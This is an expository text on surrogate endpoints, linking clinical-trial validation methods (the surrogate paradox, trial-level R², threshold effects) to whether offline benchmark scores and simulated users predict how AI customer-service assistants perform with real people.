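Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes, as happened with torcetrapib. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet earlier criteria, including those based on principal strata. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three possible sources, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

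One is whether the treatment might harm the patient directly, without going through the surrogate, as the drugs in CAST must have done.

The surrogate and the outcome may go together only because some third factor affects both, which is called confounding. For example, when a customer's claim is simple, the assistant may be more likely to earn its reward and the customer more likely to leave satisfied. The reward would then correlate with satisfaction even if pushing more claims through to a refund made customers slightly worse off.

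The last source is what VanderWeele calls a lack of transitivity. The treatment might improve S only in some people, while S affects T only in others. Both effects then appear on average, but they don't combine to improve T. This is easy to overlook because each average looks reassuring.

Suppose 80 percent of the shop's customers have routine claims. Staff review these the next day and correct any mistakes, so the assistant's score doesn't affect whether these customers get what they want. The other 20 percent have unusual claims that nobody reviews, and for them the outcome equals the score. The new version asks fewer questions, which helps it with routine claims and hurts it with unusual ones.

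| Customers | Share | Old score | New score | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Unusual claims | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| All | 100% | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

The average score changes by 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = +0.10, and the average outcome by 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06. The new version affects customers only through the score, and a higher score never makes anyone's outcome worse. Raising every customer's score by 0.1 would raise the average outcome by 0.02. The average outcome falls because the new version lowers scores for the 20% of customers whose outcomes depend on them, while the increases go to customers whose outcomes don't.

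The criteria give different results for this example. No customer's outcome changes unless their score does, so the score has causal necessity, and principal stratification would not rule it out as a surrogate.

We can apply the central 1989 condition by treating the scores as chances of earning the reward and supposing that half of the customers with routine claims get what they want under either version. With the old version, 60 percent of customers whose conversations earn the reward get what they want, compared with 40 percent of the rest. With the new version, about 53 and 30 percent do. The reward predicts a good outcome under both versions, but the condition fails because customers do worse with the new version whether or not their conversations earn the reward. This happens because the mix of customers who earn the reward changes, with unusual claims falling from 20 percent of rewarded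 conversations to only about 7 percent.

A shop that recorded both the reward and the outcome for each customer could therefore discover the problem, given enough customers. With only 100 customers on each version, gaps of 7 and 10 percentage points would usually be indistinguishable from chance, and the shop might conclude that its data were consistent with a good surrogate.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and involve only observed data, so researchers can test them. Many earlier conditions required knowing what would have happened to the same person under the other treatment.

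### When the score and the outcome come from different people

The calculation for the refund assistant needs both the reward and the outcome for each customer. A test with simulated users usually can't supply these pairs, because the scores come from simulated users and the outcomes from real customers. Schultzberg concludes that there is no natural way to assess the 1989 criteria in this setting.

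The shop can still test two of the four criteria: whether the new version changes the score in simulated conversations and, with a randomised experiment, whether it changes the outcome for real customers. The other two are whether the score predicts the outcome and whether the version still matters once we know the score. Testing these requires paired scores and outcomes, which the shop doesn't have. In the example above, the shop would learn that the score rose by 10 points and the outcome fell by 6, but it could not tell which of VanderWeele's sources was responsible.

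Developers often have other evidence that a test is valid. For example, a language-model judge may agree with human graders about individual replies, or a benchmark may rank models in the same order as people do. Schultzberg distinguishes both from individual-level surrogacy, because neither measures what happened to a user whose assistant scored well.

The shop could create pairs by scoring real conversations the same way, though they have no answer key, and then following up on those customers. If the score then met the criteria, the shop would have evidence that the scoring rule captures what customers care about, but still none about simulated customers, because the comparison didn't include them.

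### Simulators matched to participants

Building one simulated user for each participant, as in the study PRISM-X, comes closest to a shared unit. Suppose the shop recruits 1,000 customers and gives each one a simulator with that customer's claim, goal and past messages. It randomly assigns each customer to the old or new version, runs the matching simulator with the same version, and later asks the customers whether they got what they wanted. Each customer then has a simulator score and an outcome, so the shop can estimate the proportion explained and all the quantities in the 1989 criteria.

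The shop can also run each customer's simulator with both versions, as many times as it likes, and so obtain both S(0) and S(1), whereas researchers in a drug trial can observe only one of these for each patient. The shop could then sort the customers by whether their simulators gained or lost from the change and compare the real outcomes under the two versions within each group. If the simulators were accurate, the example above would show no effect among the 80 percent of customers whose simulators gained and a fall of 0.3 among the 20 percent whose simulators lost.

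If the matched scores in these pairs satisfied the central condition, they would predict the outcome very well, but they would not show that the assistant helps people by changing the score. In SHEP, the drug lowered a patient's blood pressure, which could then affect that patient's arteries. A simulated conversation has no effect on the customer it imitates, whose outcome depends on a separate conversation with the assistant.

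A simulator may also match its customer poorly. Repeated runs average out random variation in a simulator's behaviour, but they cannot correct a simulator that is consistently more patient than its customer. The shop would have to build each simulator from information collected before the trial, since one based on the customer's conversation during the trial could reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict. The shop would still observe each customer's outcome under only one version.

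*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a treatment's effect on each person's surrogate predicts its effect on that person's outcome. No trial observes the same person both with and without the treatment, so many different answers can fit the same data. Researchers usually assume one convenient relationship between the results with and without treatment. Liu and colleagues instead consider a range of relationships compatible with the data and choose the transformation of the surrogate that performs best in the worst case.

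Ignoring the surrogate scores zero on the measure. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate's effects point the wrong way, the chosen transformation shrinks towards zero. A positive result means that the two effects go together, on average across people, under every relationship in the range. A result of zero means that the data cannot support using the surrogate, though it may still be a good one. Ignoring the surrogate in that case is a sensible default for a developer too. But the method needs the surrogate and the outcome from the same people, so the shop could apply it to matched simulators but not to an ordinary benchmark.

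The surrogate paradox would still be possible even with a positive result. Liu and colleagues note that agreement between individual effects does not by itself guarantee agreement between average effects. The refund example shows this. If we multiply each customer's change in score by their change in outcome and average the products, the routine claims contribute nothing and the unusual ones contribute 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.018. The individual effects agree in direction wherever the outcome changes, but the average score goes up while the average outcome goes down.

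## Whether gains on the surrogate predict gains on the outcome across many trials

The shop can still compare treatment effects. Each change it has tested on both simulated and real customers provides one pair of effects. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many interventions, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint. Medical statisticians turned to this comparison because even a trial with thousands of patients yields only one effect on each endpoint, and a single pair cannot show how the two effects vary together.

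### From many trials to one line

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out a method with two stages. The first estimates both treatment effects in every trial that measured both endpoints. For the patients in trial i,

S = aᵢ + αᵢZ + error

T = bᵢ + βᵢZ + error,

where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, aᵢ and bᵢ are the control group's averages, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint. In SHEP, α was −12.4 mmHg and β was about −2.4 strokes per hundred people.

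The second stage treats each trial as one point on a graph and fits a line through the points:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error.

The slope λ₁ works like an exchange rate between the two effects. The trial-level R² measures how closely the points follow the line:

R²(trial) = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β)).

R² is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 if the two effects are uncorrelated. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, also describe a fuller version that uses the control group's average surrogate value as a second predictor. They don't set a cutoff for an acceptable R², because they think the decision will always involve clinical judgement.

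To use the line for a new drug, researchers measure the drug's effect on the surrogate, read off the predicted effect on the outcome, and put an interval around the prediction. The interval must allow for the scatter of past trials around the line and for uncertainty about the line. The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed in 2006, is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which every value in the interval is a benefit.

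Burzykowski's slides *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* give data from ten trials of chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients in total. The surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and the true endpoint is overall survival. Each effect is a hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. On a log scale, the slope relating the effect on overall survival to the effect on progression-free survival is 0.82, so a treatment that halves the hazard of progression should cut the hazard of death by a little over 40 percent. The trial-level R² is 0.93.

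An ordinary 95 percent prediction interval around this line excludes zero survival benefit only when the hazard ratio for progression is below about 0.74. Based on these ten trials, a new drug would therefore have to cut the hazard of progression by roughly 26 percent to justify predicting any gain in survival. Three of the ten trials had effects that large.

However, one trial accounts for much of the R². It had only 148 patients, and its hazard ratios were about 0.25 for progression and 0.30 for death, far more extreme than in any other trial. Without it, the R² for the remaining nine is about 0.55. The survival effects in those nine vary little more than we would expect by chance given their standard errors, so they provide little evidence for or against the relation. Removing the extreme trial changes the threshold much less, from a hazard ratio of 0.74 to about 0.69. R² compares the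 scatter around the line with the overall spread of the effects, and a single extreme trial can greatly increase that spread. The threshold depends more directly on the scatter, and a developer can compare it with a new result in the same units.

### Strong and weak cases in cancer

The best-known success is in chemotherapy given after colon cancer surgery. Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005), in *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials to test whether three-year disease-free survival, meaning survival without the cancer returning, could replace five-year overall survival. Across comparisons, the hazard ratios for the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.92, or an R² of about 0.85. In 23 of 25 comparisons, significance tests on the two endpoints led to the same conclusion.

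The course of the disease helps explain this. Eighty percent of recurrences came within the first three years, and the median time from recurrence to death was 12 months. Of the patients whose cancer had returned by three years, 91 percent died before five years. A treatment that prevented early recurrences was therefore likely to improve survival too. Even so, Sargent and colleagues warn that marginally significant gains in disease-free survival may not lead to significant gains in overall survival. A surrogate threshold effect guards against this, because a small gain can fall short of the threshold even when the R² is high.

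Progression-free survival has been a weaker surrogate in other advanced cancers. *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors* (Ciani, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed meta-analyses of progression-free survival and the closely related time to progression, and found that their association with overall survival was generally low. For some tumours, nobody had studied how treatment effects on these measures relate to effects on overall survival. Under the criteria of Germany's institute for quality in health care, the evidence was acceptable only for progression-free survival in metastatic colorectal and ovarian cancer treated with cell-killing drugs. The results are probably weaker partly because patients whose cancer progresses often go on to other treatments, which also affect how long they live.

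How well gains on a surrogate predict gains on the outcome can vary widely, even within one disease. For locally advanced head and neck cancer, Burzykowski's slides show trial-level R² values from 0.52 to 0.96 across two candidate surrogates and two kinds of treatment.

Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, had only one trial of interferon-α for eye disease, so they treated 37 of its centres as if each were a small trial. The R² between the effects on vision at six months and at one year was 0.38, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.61. They concluded that the effect at six months could not accurately predict the effect at one year, although both endpoints came from the same vision chart.

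### Why validity belongs to a class of treatments

A line fitted to past trials can predict the result of the next one only if the new treatment works in much the same way as the earlier ones. LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate for statins, which reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, but it can be a poor one for drugs that work differently. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that the rate of major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, fell by about a fifth for each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dl) reduction in LDL.

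Hormone therapy after menopause also lowers LDL. The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (1998) randomly assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to hormones or a placebo. LDL fell by 11 percent more in the hormone group, but 172 women in that group had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on the placebo. Based on the statin results, hormones should have reduced events by roughly a tenth, which a trial of this size could easily miss. But in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which gave the same hormones to much healthier women, reported about 29 percent more coronary events than with a placebo. In ILLUMINATE, LDL also fell with torcetrapib while cardiovascular events rose.

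Neither result refutes the relation for statins. Hormones and torcetrapib have other effects on the body that nobody could have discovered from statin trials. Burzykowski recommends validating a surrogate across several classes of treatment, and calls applying the model to a new mechanism a "leap of faith" that needs biological arguments as well as statistics.

How well a surrogate predicts the outcome also depends on the patients. In *Two or three year disease-free survival (DFS) as a primary end-point*, Sargent, Shi and colleagues studied colon cancer again, using 12,676 patients from six trials, some of which tested the newer drugs oxaliplatin or irinotecan. They note that the earlier work had suggested a stronger link between disease-free and overall survival in stage III cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes, than in stage II.

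For the refund assistant, one class of changes might be rewordings of its instructions, and another might be replacements of the underlying language model. Results from twenty past changes to the instructions could show that rewordings that raised the score usually improved service too. They would be poor evidence about replacing the model, because a new model might write in a different style, make different mistakes, and respond differently to impatient customers.

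### What developers usually validate instead

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that a developer might make when calling a test valid.

| Claim | Unit of comparison | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One reply | The automatic judge and human graders agree on which replies are correct |
| Cross-system | One model | The benchmark ranks different models in the same order as people do |
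| Individual-level | One user | The score accounts for the version's whole effect on that user's outcome |
| Trial-level | One change | Changes that raise the score more also help real customers more |

Developers mostly collect evidence for the first two claims, but they need the last one to decide whether to release a change, because that decision depends on the change's effect.

Schultzberg uses two artificial cases to prove that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. In one, every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score, which satisfies the 1989 criteria within each experiment. But the relation between score and outcome differs from change to change. The outcome rises by 1 point for half of the changes and falls by 1 point for the rest, regardless of how much the score rose. A developer who knows the gain in score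 therefore has only a 50 percent chance of correctly guessing whether users benefited.

In the other case, every change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but separate random influences affect each user's score and outcome. A user's score then only partly indicates which version that user had, so knowing the version still helps to predict the outcome even when we know the score. The 1989 criteria therefore fail in every experiment, even though the gain in score perfectly predicts the average gain in outcome.

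This second case is encouraging for simulated users. Simulated conversations don't affect real customers, but their scores could still be an excellent trial-level surrogate if the same changes helped both simulated and real customers. Alonso and colleagues similarly argue that in medicine, a surrogate that is poor for individual patients may be very promising for predicting treatment effects.

### How noise hides a relation

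Both effects in a pair are estimates, because a benchmark has a limited number of conversations and an experiment has a limited number of customers. The resulting noise makes the points on the graph more scattered than the true effects would be, so the observed R² is lower than the R² between the true effects.

In Schultzberg's example, the true effects of past changes on the score have a variance of 4, in squared percentage points, and measurement noise adds 1. The share of the observed variance that reflects real differences is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so the share is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the developer will observe about

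0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who saw 0.24 might abandon a useful benchmark. Running more simulated conversations would help only a little, because most of the loss comes from the experiments with real customers. Even a perfectly measured score would raise the observed value only to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The usual remedy is to estimate the variance due to noise from each experiment's standard errors and subtract it before calculating R². Schultzberg tested this on simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both effects. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected one was 0.03 too high. The corrected estimate still had a typical error of about 0.17, so the correction removes most of the bias but leaves the estimate imprecise.

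The subtraction also assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated, which is often false in medicine because the same patients supply both endpoints. In the ten colorectal trials, these errors had correlations of about 0.75 to 0.85, and Burzykowski had to allow for this when he corrected the R² from 0.93 to 0.98. Analysts who ignore such correlations can find a relation that is mostly shared noise. In Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.3 raised the average estimate of R² to 0.86 when the true value was 0.60.

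Simulated users have an advantage here because the score comes from simulated conversations and the outcome from real customers, so chance errors in the two should be largely unrelated. The shop would lose this advantage if it scored transcripts from the live experiment and compared those scores with the same customers' outcomes.

### How pooling creates a relation

Mixing classes of intervention can produce a high R² even when effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated within each class. Suppose that the shop's records contain equal numbers of prompt edits and model replacements. On average, the prompt edits, which were mostly made to save money, lowered both the score and the outcome by 3 points, and the model replacements raised both by 3 points. Within each class, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1.

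When the shop pools the two classes, the gap between their averages adds 3² = 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance. The squared correlation is then

9² / ((1 + 9) × (1 + 9)) = 81/100 = 0.81.

The benchmark only separates model replacements from prompt edits, which the shop could already tell apart, even though it looks as good a surrogate as disease-free survival in colon cancer. Between two prompt edits, the one with the higher score is no more likely to be the better one.

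Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme mixture, in which one class had an R² of 0.72 and the other 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, far too low for one class and far too high for the other. He therefore recommends defining the classes before looking at the relation, and testing whether the slope is the same in each.

A benchmark that ranks models in the same order as human raters can have the same problem. If the models range from very weak to very strong, almost any sensible test will put them in roughly the right order, so the matching order is weak evidence that the benchmark can detect the effect of a rewritten refund policy.

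### What companies have found

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports production data of the kind the method needs. The team at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, built an assistant for people asking where their new card was. They compared ten successive variants with the original version, V0. For each variant, they plotted the change in the average failure rate on offline tests, scored by language-model judges, against the change in customer satisfaction. To measure satisfaction, they asked customers right after the conversation how likely they were to recommend the service.

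Variants with lower failure rates had higher satisfaction. V8 and V10 had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than V0's and satisfaction 37 points higher, while V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong, though they give no coefficient, and conclude that offline evaluation reliably predicts results in production.

This conclusion warrants caution because the variants were successive improvements of one assistant, which gained tools and abilities. The original could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to staff, whereas later versions could track a delivery and send a new card. Almost any sensible test would probably show that an assistant able to replace a lost card is better than one that can't. The graph is much weaker evidence that the same tests could distinguish between two similar wordings. All ten comparisons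 also share V0 as their baseline, so an error in measuring V0 would shift every point in the same direction.

The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising variants before any customer saw them, so it has no customer data on low-scoring variants that might have pleased customers. Schultzberg shows that this kind of selection can inflate the estimated R². In one of his examples, the developer keeps only changes with above-average scores. The usual noise correction then subtracts more variation than remains, and the estimated R² comes out as 1 when the true value is 0.6.

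The Nubank data also do not isolate the contribution of simulated users, because the team evaluated variants on "real and/or simulated conversations" and did not report the two separately. A variant could have looked good because the judges correctly assessed its replies to real customers' messages, which would tell us little about simulated users.

Results from Nubank's other assistants suggest that the gain in satisfaction accompanying a given drop in offline failures can vary widely. For its debt-management assistant, offline failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For its credit-limit assistant, failures on two of the tests fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The tests differed between the assistants, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a line fitted to one assistant would have predicted the other's results poorly.

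Many companies report only one pair of results, one offline and one online. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan used offline diagnosis to improve an assistant, then tested it on nearly two million users per version for 14 days. Paid orders rose by 6.13 percent. This is precise evidence that the new version increased orders, but a single pair cannot show whether larger offline gains go with larger online ones.

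The largest set of pairs comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) matched offline predictions with results from 27 experiments on a deployed assistant, which gave 489 comparisons between a new version and its control. For their basic offline score, a classifier used each version's replies in 4,832 fixed conversations to estimate whether a user would return within six hours. The online outcome was engagement over seven days. They stress that engagement is not user welfare, since someone may return because the assistant failed the first time. Their results therefore show only whether an offline score can predict an effect on engagement.

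In the earlier experiments, the classifier's score clearly favored one model in 64 comparisons between models of different capability tiers, and it was right in 57 of them. In the next five experiments, it favored the wrong model in all 22 such comparisons. The score differences in these experiments were much larger than most of the earlier ones. Among the few earlier comparisons with unusually large positive differences, the score had clearly favored one model in seven and was wrong in six of those. A developer who looked only at the overall record would have put the most trust in large score differences, which were the least reliable.

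Li and colleagues also built a composite prediction that combined the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower tier than the old one. They fixed the formula before these experiments began, and it predicted the right direction in all 22 cases. In the following eight experiments it never predicted the wrong direction, while the classifier alone did so 31 times. But in the batch with the reversal, the composite's success came entirely from the information about tiers, and removing the classifier's score would not have changed any of the 22 predicted directions. Most decisions about prompts and training checkpoints involve models in the same tier, where the composite had no established advantage over the classifier.

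Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated users improve the prediction. In the main analysis, the assistant wrote only one reply to each fixed conversation. In a separate study, a simulated user continued the conversation for up to eight turns. On 130 comparisons from six experiments, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 68 percent to 82 percent with three simulated turns, but only to 76 percent with eight. But the researchers had chosen the best settings on these same comparisons. On a broader set of 218 comparisons from 11 experiments, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Simulated turns also did not fix the score in the batch where it had failed. With 1,000 selected conversations, it produced 25 clear results, none of them correct and seven in the wrong direction.

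### How many interventions it would take

No public collection seems to pair each change's effect on simulated users with its effect on real people. Meta masked its experiments and withheld the coefficients of its formula, and Nubank published a graph of its variants. Schultzberg demonstrated his method on a public archive of headline tests, which involves neither assistants nor simulated users. Outside researchers therefore cannot estimate a trial-level R² for a benchmark such as τ-bench from published data, and any claim that its gains carry over to customers needs other evidence.

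The number of pairs needed depends on how precisely the developer needs to know the relation. Suppose the refund shop measures every effect in its twenty pairs perfectly and finds an R² of 0.6. The usual 95 percent interval would still run from about 0.26 to 0.82. With 100 pairs it would run from about 0.47 to 0.71, and with 200 from about 0.51 to 0.68. With twenty pairs, the developer can therefore tell that some relation exists, but can't distinguish a weak surrogate from a good one. Measurement noise widens all these intervals.

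Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a similar number of past changes is needed. He used records of past changes to set a score above which a developer could release a change without a live experiment, aiming for at most 5 percent of such releases to harm users or fail to benefit them. The rule exceeded this limit in 20 percent of simulated records with 100 past changes, 13 percent of those with 200, and 6 percent of those with 400. A reasonable target is therefore one or two hundred changes, and more if mistakes would be serious. The changes must all come from a single class, since adding model replacements to a record of prompt edits may only recreate the pooling problem.

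Counting comparisons can overstate the evidence. Meta's 489 comparisons came from only 27 experiments, and many of them shared a control group or tested closely related versions. They are equivalent to somewhere between 27 and 489 independent comparisons, probably much closer to 27.

Medical researchers with too few trials sometimes divide them into smaller units, as Alonso and colleagues did with the eye clinics. Molenberghs and colleagues had five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone, and they warn that a regression on five points can give unreliable or overly optimistic values. They considered using the 176 investigators who treated the patients as units instead, but some investigators had only two patients. The refund shop could split each experiment by country or type of product. This might show whether the relation differs between groups of customers, but the estimates would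 be noisier and would still cover the same few changes, so they would add little evidence about how the next change will behave.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. In Schultzberg's example, a typical experiment measures the effect on customers with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If about 70 percent of customers get what they want, this precision requires about 47,000 customers for each version. Two hundred such experiments would need nearly 19 million, although a large company can reduce the total by enrolling the same customers in several unrelated experiments. The shop would need far fewer customers if it tested changes with large effects, but it would then learn about large changes, and most of the decisions it wants to base on the benchmark are about small ones.

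## How simulated users differ from the people they stand for

A shop that cannot afford hundreds of live experiments can still examine its simulated customers. Most are role-played simulators, general models that developers instruct to act as a user. Others are fine-tuned simulators, which developers have trained further on real users' messages. Researchers can give either kind the same tasks and assistant as a group of people and compare what happens.

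A simulator has level fidelity if it does something, such as leaving out the order number, as often as real users do. It has effect fidelity if its behaviour changes as much as theirs when the assistant changes. Effect fidelity matters more for a release decision, which depends on the difference between two versions. If simulated customers are too easy on both versions by the same amount, the comparison is still fair.

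But an error in the measured success rate can easily become an error in the measured difference between two versions. Suppose the refund assistant's new version succeeds with 90 percent of customers who give all their details at once, and the old version with 80 percent. When customers leave something out, the new version guesses and succeeds with 50 percent of them, while the old version asks and succeeds with 75 percent. If 90 percent of simulated customers give all their details, the new version's overall success rate in simulation is 86 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the old one. If only half of real customers do, the new version is worse in practice, with a success rate of 70 percent compared with 77.5 percent.

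### The same tasks with people and with models

Direct comparisons between simulated users and people are recent, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described them as scarce. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer in all 165 of the original τ-bench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout. They recruited 451 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's hidden instruction, chatted as the customer, and typed a stop command when finished. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers.

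They compared people and models on four dimensions of behaviour, using word lists and text patterns to count features of each message.

GPT-4o differed from people in communication style, including message length and politeness. When it played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3 percent of messages from people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 percent of people's messages and 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the assistant asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed only those, while GPT-4o began with "Sure!", wrote a full sentence and apologized for forgetting the order number.

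The information pattern is how much customers reveal and when. In the air purifier task, the simulated customer finished in three turns, while the human participant took eight and gave details only when the assistant asked for them. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6 percent of messages, twice the human rate. For example, while exchanging a luggage set, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today". UserLM-8B instead expressed certainty too often, in 10.6 percent of messages compared with 1.0 percent for people.

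Error reaction is how customers respond when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong reservation, and the participant bluntly told it so more than once. The simulated customer apologised for not knowing which reservation was right and told the assistant to add three bags to the one it had found. GPT-4o switched to another request or approach in 19.1 percent of messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, however, GPT-5-mini switched less often than people did. Error reaction is the weakest of the four measures because its word lists are applied to every message, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

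To turn these counts into scores, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's value M for each feature with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. Each dimension's score, D1 to D4, is the average over its features, and the User-Sim Index (USI) combines them with two other measures:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

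ECE is a calibration error that compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and real users. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of finished conversations agree with people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while the same comparison between groups of participants gave 92.7. Among the behavioural dimensions, the gap was widest for communication style, where no model scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

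The assistant earned the automatic reward in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, earning the reward in up to 77.8 percent of conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and tolerating mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not vary these behaviours one at a time, so we can't tell which of them produced the extra successes. The assistant did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

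### Errors in both directions

Average success rates can agree even when a simulator is wrong about most tasks. The expected calibration error guards against this by grouping tasks by difficulty and comparing success within each group:

ECE = Σ_b w_b × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where w_b is the share of tasks in group b, and the two p's are the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users. Suppose that 40 percent of the refund shop's test claims are hard and 60 percent are easy. On hard claims, the assistant succeeds with 30 percent of simulated customers and 45 percent of real ones. On easy claims, it succeeds with 90 and 80 percent. The overall success rate is 66 percent in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percentage points, or 0.12.

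In Zhou and colleagues' study, the calibration error between groups of participants was 0.081. GPT-4o's error was close to that, at 0.096, while GPT-5.1's was 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was also 0.081, yet its index of 60.3 was among the lowest. An assistant can evidently succeed about as often with a simulator as with people even if the simulator behaves quite differently from them.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of measure to the τ-bench shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, success was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points is slightly larger than the refund assistant's 8-point gain, so a shop that upgraded its simulator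 between two tests could mistake the upgrade's effect for an improvement in the assistant.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the assistant had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. The researchers recruited people in nine groups defined by country, dialect and age, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four tasks.

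With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in simulation. The calibration error was 15.1 points, and simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The assistant succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs.

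Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using the same five runs they compared with people. A task that the assistant completes 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, so the hardest group probably included tasks on which the assistant had been unlucky. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is a firmer result, because chance is a poor explanation for the 60 percent group. The average over all shop tasks was 68 percent, so if luck affected that group, its true rate should be higher than 60 percent, but the rate with people was 21 points lower.

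The assistant also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English (SAE), at 39.4 percent against 50.6 percent. The difference grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4 percent for AAVE speakers and 52.1 percent for SAE speakers, although this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for SAE speakers. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, all the SAE speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

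Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 percent in Nigeria and 43.5 percent in Kenya, and the country differences were not statistically significant.

The standard simulator gives one result for all these groups. If an update helped the shop's assistant understand customers it had been misreading, the benchmark score might not change, because the simulated customers never wrote the way those customers do.

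### Better instructions and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues tried prompting a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. In the new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
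| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it now hedged about twice as often as people, and it showed less emotion despite the instruction to show more. The index fell by more than six points. These results come from one prompt for one model, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that prompting can never work.

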